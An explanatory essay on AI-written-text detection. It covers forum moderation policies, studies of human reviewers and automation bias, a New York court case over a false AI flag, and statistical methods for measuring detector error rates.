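Authors on LessWrong may still publish AI text if they put it in a marked block, where it won't trigger a rejection. Text that a model has only lightly edited needs no block. One moderator drew the line somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. The rule exists because readers should be able to treat a post as its author's testimony and trust, for example, that somebody was surprised if the post says "I was surprised by this".

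Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly rejects more posts. LessWrong's moderators may have lowered it because they now mind wrong rejections less, or because they found that posts just under the old threshold were nearly all AI-written, which would mean it had been too high by their own standards. LessWrong announced the change without giving either threshold or any error rates, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

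Extending the check to established members is riskier than it looks, because their base rate is probably lower. In 2025, an administrator commenting on LessWrong's previous policy was "quite confident" that a lot of new submissions were AI-generated. Moderators said in 2026 that members with high standing also misjudged their use of AI too often, but less often than newcomers. The same score is therefore weaker evidence against an established member. This hardly matters if Pangram's false positive rate on LessWrong posts is near the 0.01% in the last row of the table, but it matters a lot if the lower threshold has pushed the rate towards 1%.

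LessWrong lets authors who have used a model heavily but stand behind every word ask the moderators for permission before publishing. The AI researcher Neel Nanda worried that the rule would catch several of Nanda's popular posts. Nanda had dictated a draft of each, had Gemini rewrite it using samples of Nanda's earlier writing as a guide, and then edited the result. The moderators checked four of the posts, which all scored 0.0, and were happy to allow them. But Epoch AI's tests suggest that less careful writers can also get past a detector by giving a model samples of an author's style.

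The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, first tried asking authors to disclose their AI use. Scrupulous people disclosed things they didn't need to, while some low-effort generated posts opened with a claim that the author had edited them substantially. The moderators were already checking doubtful cases with Pangram and found it "remarkably accurate". Since July 2026, the forum has scanned every post and either left it unlabelled or marked it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". It doesn't label comments.

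The EA Forum's moderators chose broad bands to avoid depending on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would go unlabelled. Authors can see their label while a post is a draft, and can dispute it afterwards by writing to the moderators or reporting their own post. These choices favour the author in doubtful cases, so the moderators evidently consider a wrong label worse than a missing one.

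A label is a much milder penalty than a rejection, since the post stays up and readers decide for themselves. By the k/(k + 1) rule, that should allow a *lower* threshold than LessWrong's, if both sites thought a missed AI post equally harmful. Yet LessWrong has moved its threshold down, and the EA Forum has deliberately set its boundaries high. The likeliest explanation is that LessWrong's moderators regard unmarked AI text as far more damaging. (The comparison is only of directions. Neither site has announced its numbers, and LessWrong's lowered threshold could still be the higher of the two.)

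An author wrongly labeled "~Entirely AI Written" could still lose most of their readers, even if nobody rejects the post. One EA Forum member commented that they probably wouldn't read a post if a model had written half the words. The moderators also move low-quality posts off the front page, and they consider fully AI-written text "overwhelmingly likely" to be low-quality or off-topic.

Showing authors the label in advance helps those who are wrongly flagged, because they can object before anyone else sees it. But it also lets anyone who wants to disguise AI text keep rewriting until the label disappears, so the forum may miss more AI text than it expects from the people trying hardest to deceive it. Authors who dispute a label must appeal to moderators who already trust Pangram and have little reason to change their minds unless they have evidence besides its score.

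## What human review adds and where it fails

A reviewer can correct a detector only with evidence that doesn't depend on the detector's score. If an editor confirms a flag because the paper sounds mechanical, the review may add nothing, since the detector probably flagged the paper for the same reason.

Reviewers can reread the text or look for evidence outside it, such as earlier drafts, version history or an interview with the author. Schnell separates three tasks that are easy to confuse: judging whether a text resembles human or machine writing, determining how it was produced, and certifying that a given person wrote it under given conditions. Rereading helps with the first task, which the detector has already done. But a misconduct charge depends on how the text was produced and who wrote it.

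### Rereading the text

Most people are bad at recognizing AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged short self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Professional readers do only slightly better. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study of 63 university lecturers who recognized 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human-written ones.

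A few people are much better at spotting AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had five such users judge 300 English articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half to match their headlines. The majority vote of the five was wrong about one article, which o1-Pro had written and they judged to be human.

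Russell and colleagues chose the five experts for their skill at detecting AI text, so they weren't typical users of AI. The researchers first gave 60 of the articles to five freelancers. One, who edited AI text every day, was almost always right. The other four, who never used language models or didn't use them for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, and rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The researchers then recruited ten more people who often used language models and had worked as editors or writers. Five of them passed a short test on articles that had fooled most of the first group, and four of those five got at least 90% of the 60 articles right. These four and the freelancer who edited AI text became the experts. Frequent use of AI for writing is a good sign in a reviewer, but six of the ten recruits who had it didn't qualify.

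The experts then judged the other 240 articles without learning which of their answers were right. Some of the AI articles had been paraphrased, and o1-Pro wrote the last batch with instructions to avoid the clues the experts said they looked for. The panel wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles in the study, but with a sample that small, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%.

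Individual experts were much less reliable than the panel. One took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, so they caught only 5 of o1-Pro's 30 ordinary articles and none of the 30 it wrote to avoid detection. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. Across the whole study, individual experts caught an average of 87% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged an average of 5.6% of the human ones.

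Few institutions will have five people read every flagged text, so it matters how informative one reader's verdict is. On the two forums, whose detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, a reader's verdict multiplies the odds that a flagged post is AI-written, just as the flag did. An average expert's verdict of "AI" raises those odds by a factor of about 15.5 (87/5.6), and a verdict of "human" lowers them by a factor of about 7. For the lecturers, the factors are only about 1.6 and 1.5.

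| Chance that a flagged post is AI-written | 10% of all posts are AI-written | 1% of all posts are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reads it | 91% | 48% |
| A lecturer says "human" | 87% | 38% |
| A lecturer says "AI" | 94% | 59% |
| An expert says "human" | 58% | 11% |
| An expert says "AI" | 99% | 93% |

The readers' rates come from articles and theses, so they are only a rough guide to forum posts. On the forum with more AI writing, a flagged post is still probably AI-written even if an expert reads it and judges it human. A moderator with a lecturer's skill could read every flagged post on either forum and have almost no good reason to change any decision.

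Even these figures are too optimistic, because they hold only if the reader and the detector make their mistakes on different texts. When Russell and colleagues' experts wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the journalist had used a word like "crucial" or "delve". The untrained readers suspected any article with unusual words or a neutral tone. Smirnov's detectors also made their worst errors on formal prose, so the reader and the detector may both wrongly flag someone for writing formally.

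The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-Pro, which are now old models. Such comparisons go out of date quickly. In the other half of the study, the researchers asked language models to do the experts' job. With their best prompt, GPT-4o caught 78% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 11% of the human ones. Less than two years later, Gemini 4 Carbon did far better with a simple prompt in tests by Desai and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers from the earlier study. We can't assume that human experts have improved at the same rate, or that the clues they relied on in 2024 still work.

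Training might help. In one study that *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites, it raised accuracy on text by the older model GPT-3 only to about 55%. But *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), which tested 254 Czech speakers, found that participants improved significantly if they were told immediately after each answer whether they were right. Those who received this feedback also became better at recognizing when they were guessing. Participants had initially expected AI text to be more rigid in style than it was. Their task was to say which of two texts was human-written, which is probably easier than judging a single flagged essay.

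Some detectors give reasons as well as a score. *ExaGPT* (2025) describes one that shows the user similar passages as evidence, and its developers had people judge from that evidence whether the detector was right. They still recommend weighing its output alongside other information. Reasons can make a wrong verdict easier to spot, but they direct the reviewer back to the same text, and they can be persuasive and wrong. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it used this argument on texts with human ideas and AI wording, it was right about the wording 35% of the time, compared with 80% for such texts overall. An old document can keep its date after a chatbot rewrites it, and a busy reviewer could easily miss that.

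A second detector doesn't add much of an independent check either. Desai and colleagues compared different models' explanations for the same text and found that they largely contained the same evidence and the same interpretation of it.

### Evidence from outside the text

A version history shows whether a document was written over several evenings or pasted in all at once. Notes and drafts show where the argument came from, and an interview shows whether the author can explain it. A formal style doesn't make this evidence look suspicious, so the evidence can correct a detector's mistake when another reading of the text can't. Karr and colleagues conclude from their tests on abstracts that institutions must pair any flag with drafting history, and should sanction students only when human judgment supports a finding that they didn't put in appropriate effort. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays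 in Writing Assessment* recommends setting some writing in class or under supervision, so that a teacher can compare it with what the student hands in from home.

The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize is a public example of a review that went beyond the text. In May, social media users accused the Caribbean regional winner, Jamir Nazir, of using AI. Some of them had run sections of the winning story through detectors, according to Dawn's *Short story contest marred by ‘AI allegations’* (2026). *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so.

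According to Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026), more than 7,800 writers had entered, and at least seven people had read each winning story. Another reading would probably not have settled the argument. The organizers instead interviewed all the regional winners about how they worked and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026). In late June, about a month after the accusation, the foundation announced that it was satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories. Nazir's story later won the overall prize.

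The foundation had an interest in clearing its own winners, so an outside examiner would have been more convincing. But it looked at the right kind of evidence, and did so for every regional winner instead of only the one people suspected. Even so, Scroll.in reports that *Granta*, citing the controversy, will no longer publish the prize's regional winners.

Evidence from outside the text, such as drafts and interviews, can also mislead. A student can retype a chatbot's essay slowly enough to produce a plausible version history, or ask the chatbot for rough drafts. An honest writer may have worked on paper or thrown the notes away, so missing drafts prove little. Interviews favor people who speak well under pressure. A student who has studied a chatbot's essay may also explain it well, although a teacher who mainly wants to know whether the student understands the material might mind this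 less.

### How a machine's verdict affects the reviewer

Reviewers usually know that a detector has flagged the text before they read it. Three recent experiments examined how people use a machine's judgment. They covered school grades, specialist questions and X-rays, so they don't directly measure how often reviewers wrongly confirm an AI-text flag, but reviewers of flagged text could make some of the same mistakes just as easily.

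In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10 that was deliberately wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI system. The teachers then gave their own grade. They could judge the work with little effort, because a list beside the exercise marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect.

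When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.4 points from the correct grade on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.3 points, which made the remaining error 22% larger under the AI label. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The extra deference to harsh AI grades was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those most confident with technology, although it is less certain that these groups differed from their colleagues.

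An AI-text flag is more like a harsh grade than a lenient one, since it counts against the writer. If the pattern carries over, reviewers will let a false accusation stand more often when it comes from a detector than when it comes from a colleague. The size of the effect may differ, because teachers in the experiment could work out the correct grade from the list, while nothing in an essay proves that a human wrote it. Goulas and colleagues note that this sort of ambiguity might make people rely on the machine more or think harder for themselves.

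The AI label also wasn't the main problem, because even teachers who thought a colleague had suggested the grade left almost half of a three-point error in place. The experiment had no group that graded without seeing a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of that remaining error the suggestion caused. Still, hiding the suggested grade seems at least as worthwhile as changing its label.

Research time doesn't necessarily help either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to check a GPT-4 model's answers to 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each of a question's two possible answers, then saw the model's answer and revised their estimates. They knew the model was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about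 20 minutes before giving a final probability.

Both seeing the model's answer and researching it made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But they finished with 73% to 74% of the questions right, while the model alone had scored 75%, so they would have done about as well by accepting all its answers. Half the participants also received a list of research questions written by the same model to help them check its answer, but this didn't improve their results.

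This happened because many participants, by their own accounts, treated a failure to find anything against the model's answer as evidence for it. One participant struggling with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". A reviewer checking a flagged essay is in a worse position, because they can't look up whether the flag is wrong. If they look for signs of AI, they will nearly always find a tidy list or a "moreover", but very little in the text that could be decisive evidence that a person wrote it.

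Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from Bowman and colleagues, who had found that people working with a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model did alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This approach works well when the person knows things the model doesn't. A teacher who has read a student's work all year may have such knowledge, but an editor reading a stranger's manuscript usually doesn't.

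Reviewers don't always defer to AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions and the patient's clinical history, each varied separately. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but they gave its predictions too little weight. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. Seeing the predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, because it helped when the predictions were very confident but hurt when they were uncertain.

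People who review flagged texts are more likely to make the independence mistake than any of the others. On the forum where 1% of posts are AI-written, a flagged post has a 48% chance of being AI-written. If an expert reads the post and independently concludes that it is AI-written, the chance rises to 93%. If the expert is only reacting to the stiff phrasing that set off the detector, it stays at 48%. In both cases, the moderators will feel that two separate checks have agreed.

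Access to patients' clinical histories, which the AI did not have, made the radiologists more accurate, but access to the AI's predictions did not. Drafts and version histories likewise give a reviewer information about a flagged text that the detector lacks, and this evidence suggests that a reviewer's time is better spent on them than on the detector's output. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own information properly, it is usually best to leave a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

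### Newby v Adelphi University

The New York case *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* shows how a score can pass through several stages of human review without anybody testing it. The facts come from the court's opinion (Marber, 2026).

Orion Newby started at Adelphi University in August 2024, in a program that supports autistic students. In November he handed in an essay for a world civilization course, with help from one of the program's tutors. The professor gave it a zero and reported Newby for using AI. Turnitin's detector had scored the essay 100%. The professor's report also recorded that Newby denied using AI to write it but said he had used Grammarly, which can do anything from correcting commas to rewriting paragraphs. In his account to the court, he had denied using Grammarly to write the essay.

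Newby sent the university's academic integrity officer written objections the same day. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, and both had given it a 0% chance of being AI-written. On December 3 the officer told Newby that the professor had found him responsible, and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or be barred from registering for classes.

The next day the professor wrote to Newby, surprised. He had expected the officer's team to examine the file and make its own decision. Instead, he wrote, the system seemed to treat a student as responsible by default "unless you contest the claim again", and he encouraged Newby to contest it. Newby appealed to the officer who had issued the decision. Two days later the officer rejected the appeal, explaining that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence good enough.

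So the professor thought the integrity office would judge the case, while the office announced his finding as the result. The faculty group then approved the evidence, though the professor no longer seemed to regard it as a final judgment. The opinion mentions no drafts, version history, or statement from the tutor, even though the tutor had helped with the essay.

Newby sued in July 2025. Courts in New York give private universities a lot of freedom over discipline. They step in only if a university acted arbitrarily, meaning without a sound basis in reason or regard to the facts, or failed to substantially follow its own rules. On January 28, 2026, Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She gave four main reasons:

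- The professor's email undermined the accusation, which left the university's decision without a valid basis.
- Adelphi had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, as its code of conduct promised.
- The officer had not considered the results from the other two detectors.
- The officer who made the decision also decided the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

The court faulted Adelphi for ignoring contrary results from two other detectors, although the university's own rules required it to weigh the relevant information. The court did not decide whether Newby had used AI or whether Turnitin's detector is accurate, and it did not find that the other two detectors were right. Another university that relied on the same score might win if it heard the student properly and gave its reasons.

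When three programs score the same essay and disagree, that is a good reason to doubt any one of them, and *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* warns institutions to expect this argument from people who dispute an accusation. But the disagreement doesn't show who wrote the essay, so it doesn't follow that students should collect favorable scores. Adelphi could have learned more by talking to Newby and his tutor for half an hour.

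### A better order of work and its cost

Much of this trouble comes from showing reviewers the machine's answer first. In a longer version of their paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) mention two remedies others have proposed for confirmation bias: showing the machine's prediction later, and presenting arguments for the alternatives. They tested the second remedy in a smaller experiment. People who read a model's arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions the model got wrong, but not better overall than the model alone.

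A review of flagged texts could work like this:

1. Mix the flagged texts with some that the detector passed, and give them to reviewers without scores.
2. Have each reviewer write down a verdict, a level of confidence and the reasons.
3. Only then reveal the score, and keep a record of any change of mind.
4. Before imposing a penalty, ask the author for drafts or a version history, or talk to them about the text.
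5. Send any appeal to someone who had no part in the decision.

Mixing flagged and unflagged texts matters because reviewers who see only flagged texts know the detector's verdict on each one. Mixing also provides information about AI text the detector missed, which a review of flagged texts alone can't. Adding a few texts of known authorship would give reviewers the kind of feedback that helped the Czech readers, and would show which reviewers do no better than chance. Nobody has tested this whole procedure on AI-text detection, so the case for it rests on the experiments with grades, questions and X-rays.

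On the forum with 10,000 posts, a tenth of them AI-written, the detector flagged 990. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 248 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. Reading all 10,000 posts would take 2,500 hours, so the detector still saves 90% of the labor. Mixing in one unflagged post for every flagged one would double the reviewing time to 495 hours. Mixing in one for every four flagged posts would add only 62 hours, but reviewers would soon realize that most of what they read had been flagged.

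Fifteen minutes is enough for a careful reading and a glance at a version history. Russell and colleagues' readers got through 8 to 12 articles an hour, including writing an explanation for each. A panel of five like theirs would need about 410 to 620 hours of combined work to review the 990 flags, and would cost $9,900 at the study's rate of $2 per reading. Running Pangram on all 10,000 posts would cost about $3,760 if they averaged 750 words. Russell and colleagues recommend human experts for high-stakes cases and think forums have no practical alternative to automation.

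Whether reviewing flags is worth the time depends on how many of them are wrong. The table uses the same three forums as before, under the assumption that reviewers spend 15 minutes on each flag and catch every mistake.

| AI-written posts | False positive rate | Flags | Wrong flags | Hours of review | Review time per wrong flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 990 | 90 | 248 | 2 hours 45 minutes |
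| 1% | 1% | 189 | 99 | 47 | 29 minutes |
| 1% | 0.01% | 91 | about 1 | 23 | about 23 hours |

Human review is well worth the time when half the flags are wrong, because every half hour of work spares one innocent author. If 99% of the flags are right, reviewers would spend most of a working week looking for a single mistake, and they might well miss it after seeing 90 correct flags in a row. A forum in that position could reasonably let the detector apply labels without review and have people check only the ones that authors dispute.

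A university can't save time in the same way, because the penalty is much heavier and not every wrongly accused student will contest it. Newby had to object twice and then go to court. But universities also have fewer flags to review and can speak to the people involved. If interviewing a student and looking at their drafts takes an hour, 20 flagged essays take 20 hours, and a teacher who can't spare that time can still choose not to make the accusation.

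## Measuring error rates without trusting the detector

Measuring a detector's error rates requires a set of texts whose origin is known without relying on a detector. The detector's own verdicts can't serve as the correct answers, because they would always match themselves. A similar detector's verdicts aren't much better, because two detectors trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, and those shared mistakes would be counted as correct.

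*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* used GPTZero's labels as the answer key when it tested whether admissions officers could detect AI-written essays. Five officers read up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had labelled AI-written, and rated how likely it was that AI had written them. Their ratings had an AUROC of 0.70, which the paper calls far below the accuracy of commercial detectors. But if an officer spotted an AI-written essay that GPTZero had missed, it counted as the officer's mistake, and GPTZero itself would have scored a perfect 1. The 0.70 measures how well the officers' ratings agree with GPTZero's labels, which is close to their accuracy only if GPTZero is nearly always right.

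### Text from before ChatGPT

False positives can be measured on texts from before ChatGPT, which can be treated as human-written. The admissions researchers used applications to a master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2022. Each applicant submitted about five essays, so the researchers could count both the share of essays flagged and the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay.

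| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged (range over three years) | Applicants wrongly flagged (range over three years) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Someone who submits five essays has five chances of a wrong flag, so the rates per person are several times higher than the rates per essay. If a university checks everything a student writes, and wrong flags occur at random at a rate of 0.3% per essay, a student who hands in 40 essays has about an 11% chance of at least one.

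The definition of a flag matters even more than the choice of detector here. Counting "mixed" verdicts raised the share of applicants Pangram wrongly flagged from at most 0.5% to at least 6.3%. For later years, the researchers kept only the two definitions that wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of applicants on average.

An archive may not be entirely free of AI-written text. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, and Pangram's broader rate rose from 7.2% of applicants in 2021 to 11.9% in 2022, which is more than chance would explain. Either those applicants wrote differently or some of them had used earlier AI tools, in which case a few of the "false" positives were correct. A rate measured on cleaned text also may not hold for files as students upload them. Before scoring the essays from all six years of the study, the researchers removed headers, essay prompts and leftover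 formatting marks, which changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to something else.

The old texts also have to be the same kind of text as the new ones. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, checked a method called Alpha, which estimates how much of a whole collection is AI-written from the adjectives in it. For computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when the true share was close to zero, Alpha gave 1.9% for ordinary papers but 13.1% for review papers. A test on ordinary papers alone would have given no hint of the problem. (Pangram flagged none of the old papers they ran it on.)

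*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* repeats this check on a much larger scale. It covers 5.1 million pages from 71 web snapshots taken between 2019 and August 2026, and treats pages in the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as human-written. Its main detector is open Pangram, a free model released with EditLens. At a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, the detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pre-2022 pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones.

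A small archive of human texts can't show that a detector's error rate is very low, even if the detector flags none of them. If a detector wrongly flags a share p of human texts, the chance that it flags none of n texts is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). When np is 3, that chance is about 5%. So if a detector makes no errors on n texts, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how drug companies use this *rule of three* to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but their true rates could still be as high as 0.6%. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 human texts with no flags, or about 47,000 with one.

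The rule assumes that each text is independent evidence. On the old web pages, wrong flags clustered on particular websites, possibly because a site's template triggered open Pangram. A sample of 30,000 pages from a few dozen sites would therefore be much weaker evidence than one page from each of 30,000 sites.

### Text that a model is known to have written

An archive of old texts contains no AI writing, so it can't show how much a detector misses. To measure that, somebody has to generate AI text. A school could put its own essay questions to several current models and count how many of the answers get past the detector. The result will depend on which models it uses, how it prompts them and whether anyone edits the answers, and the school doesn't know which models its students use or how they prompt and edit. In the web study, open Pangram detected 66% to 100% of English texts with any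 AI involvement, depending on the test collection, counting only collections it hadn't trained on. Binoculars detected 36% to 73%.

One of those collections, AITDNA, comes closer to how people write with AI. Its makers recruited people who wrote 95 texts alone and 258 with a current language model, and they recorded how much of each text the model produced. The model wrote 77% of the median joint text. Open Pangram flagged 94% of the joint texts, while Binoculars flagged only 34%. But open Pangram also flagged at least a quarter of the joint texts in which the model had written less than a quarter of the words. Whether those flags are errors depends on the rule a school or journal wants to enforce, so it has to decide what counts as AI-written before it can measure a detector's error rate.

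A detector looks more accurate than it is when the test texts resemble its training data. Open Pangram was trained on the training part of the EditLens collection and was nearly perfect on the test part, which it hadn't seen but which the same team had prepared in the same way. Its sensitivity to fully AI-generated English text was 89.9% with those test texts included and 72.5% without them. The researchers left them out for open Pangram but kept them for Binoculars, which doesn't train on labelled examples and so gets no advantage from them.

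It's harder for outsiders to judge this sort of overlap when a company tests its own product. In 2026, GPTZero reported that its detector missed 0.7% of Jabarian and Imas's AI passages and wrongly flagged one of the 1,992 human ones, whereas the original audit had found about 14 false flags. The company says the auditors used the wrong number from its output, an average over sentences instead of the score for the whole document. This correction is plausible, and it matters because those 14 errors made GPTZero look unusable under a strict limit on false positives. But the company also tested a version of its detector from December 2025, months after the audit came out, and it says it trains on other data from the same domains as the test, but not on the test itself. We can't tell how much each of these differences contributed to the improvement. A school can avoid this problem by writing its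 own prompts, using recent models and keeping the resulting texts private.

### Checking what the detector passed

Generated texts can't settle how much real AI writing gets through, since real users may prompt and edit differently. The direct way to find out is to examine some of the texts that the detector didn't flag. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
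| AI-written | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Human-written | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 69 | 931 | 1,000 |

Moderators who investigate all 69 flags will find that 60 were right, a precision of 87%. But checking only flagged posts won't uncover the 40 of 100 AI posts that the detector missed, so the moderators may conclude that it is working well.

If the moderators also investigate a random 200 of the 931 unflagged posts, they should find about 9 AI posts. Scaled up to all 931, that suggests about 42 misses and a sensitivity of 60 out of 102, or 59%, close to the true 60%. But a sample of this size could easily contain as few as 4 AI posts or as many as 14, which would put the estimated sensitivity anywhere from 76% down to 48%. This sample can rule out a sensitivity of 95% but not one of 70%.

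The method works badly when AI writing is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 posts were AI-written and the detector missed 4, a sample of 200 would probably contain at most one of those 4. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold can help, as long as the moderators weight the results to correct for it and still check some posts with very low scores, where the detector's worst misses would be.

All of this assumes that the moderators can tell who wrote a post. Suppose they only reread the 200 posts, and are as good as the average expert in Russell and colleagues' study, who caught 87% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of human ones. They would call about 18 of the posts AI-written, and about 11 of those verdicts would be wrong. Scaled up, that suggests about 85 misses instead of 40. Even a small false-positive rate greatly inflates the estimate, because nearly all the unflagged posts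 are human-written. So the moderators need drafts or version histories for these posts too, and they'd have to explain to some authors that they were picked at random and aren't being accused.

### A second detector of a different kind

A second detector can also reveal what the first one misses, if the two make their mistakes independently. Any two detectors that work at all will often agree because both tend to flag AI text, so independence has to be judged among texts of the same origin. Two detectors are *conditionally independent* if, among human texts, a flag from one makes a flag from the other no more likely, and the same is true among AI texts.

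Suppose detectors A and B never flag human writing. Of 1,000 posts, A flags 60 and B flags 50, including 30 that A also flagged. All 50 of B's posts are AI-written and A caught 30 of them, so A's sensitivity is about 60%. If A catches 60% of AI posts and flagged 60, there must be about 100 AI posts in all. This estimate doesn't require anyone to label the posts. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Real detectors do flag some human writing, but we can measure how often by running them on texts that predate AI writing.

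The calculation goes wrong if the detectors tend to miss the same texts. Suppose A and B overlap on 40 posts instead of 30. The same reasoning then puts A's sensitivity at 80% and the number of AI posts at 75. The estimate leaves out 25 AI posts because they are hard for both detectors to catch.

The web study tested how independent its detectors' errors were. Open Pangram is a trained classifier, while Binoculars measures how predictable the wording is. Both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million old pages containing English, close to the roughly 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. The correlation was −0.002, where 0 would mean independence and 1 would mean that they always made the same errors. On AI text, their misses were moderately correlated, at 0.27 on RAID, a large public benchmark.

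The researchers also tried Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the developer of open Pangram. On RAID, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that open Pangram missed but only 4% of the texts that open Pangram caught, and the correlation was 0.43. In the example with 100 AI posts, a correlation of 0.27 would cut the estimate to about 82, and 0.43 would cut it to about 74. The researchers excluded Pangram 4 from their main calculation because including it would have meant counting much of the same evidence twice. They kept Binoculars and expect its smaller correlation to have a limited effect on their results, though they haven't measured that effect.

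Pangram 4 was still useful for checking open Pangram's flags on the old pages, since some of those pages might have contained text from early language models. The researchers ran Pangram 4 on a random sample of 20,100 old pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of them, and Pangram 4 flagged none of those. This disagreement is good evidence that open Pangram's flags were mistakes, although agreement between such similar detectors would have meant little.

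Independent errors also help an editor judge individual texts. On the old pages containing English, open Pangram wrongly flagged about 10% and Binoculars about 3%, but only 0.3% were flagged by both. Requiring both flags also lets more AI text through. On RAID, each detector caught about 72% of the AI texts, but only 58% were flagged by both.

### Correcting the share of flagged texts

Sometimes nobody needs a verdict on any one text. A journal may only want to know what share of its submissions are AI-written, and it can estimate that from the share its detector flags. If π is the true share, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, then

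flag rate = sπ + f(1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. The numerator removes the flags we would expect if every text were human, and dividing by the denominator scales the result up to account for AI text the detector missed. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula does not work when s equals f. In that case, the detector flags human and AI texts equally often, so its flags give no information about how many there are of each.

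Suppose a detector flags 12% of a journal's submissions. The answer depends heavily on which error rates the journal uses:

| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Estimated AI-written share |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 72.5% | 11.0% |
| 4.5% | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 72.5% | 15.4% |

The first row uses open Pangram's sensitivity without the texts that resemble its training data, and the second uses its sensitivity with those texts included. Including them lowers the estimated amount of AI writing by about a fifth. The last row uses the 1% false positive rate that open Pangram was supposed to have, instead of the 4.5% it had on English web pages, which causes an even larger error.

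The correction also makes the result less certain, because the journal has only estimated the error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for this. They developed it for language models that grade other models' answers, but the mathematics is the same. If r is the flag rate among n submissions, and the journal measured f on m₀ human texts and s on m₁ AI texts, then

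standard error ≈ √[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] ÷ (s − f)

A 95% range is about two standard errors either way. If the journal has 10,000 submissions and measured each error rate on 200 texts, its estimate is 11.0%, give or take 4 points. A common shortcut is to treat the error rates as exact, which leaves only the first term and gives a badly misleading margin of 0.9 points. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes four methods for calculating such ranges, three of which assume the error rates are known exactly.

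By the same formula, testing 2,000 human texts instead of 200 reduces the margin from 4 points to 1.8, while increasing only the AI texts to 2,000 reduces it to 3.9. When AI writing is uncommon, most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, so a journal should focus extra testing on old human texts, which are also the easiest to collect.

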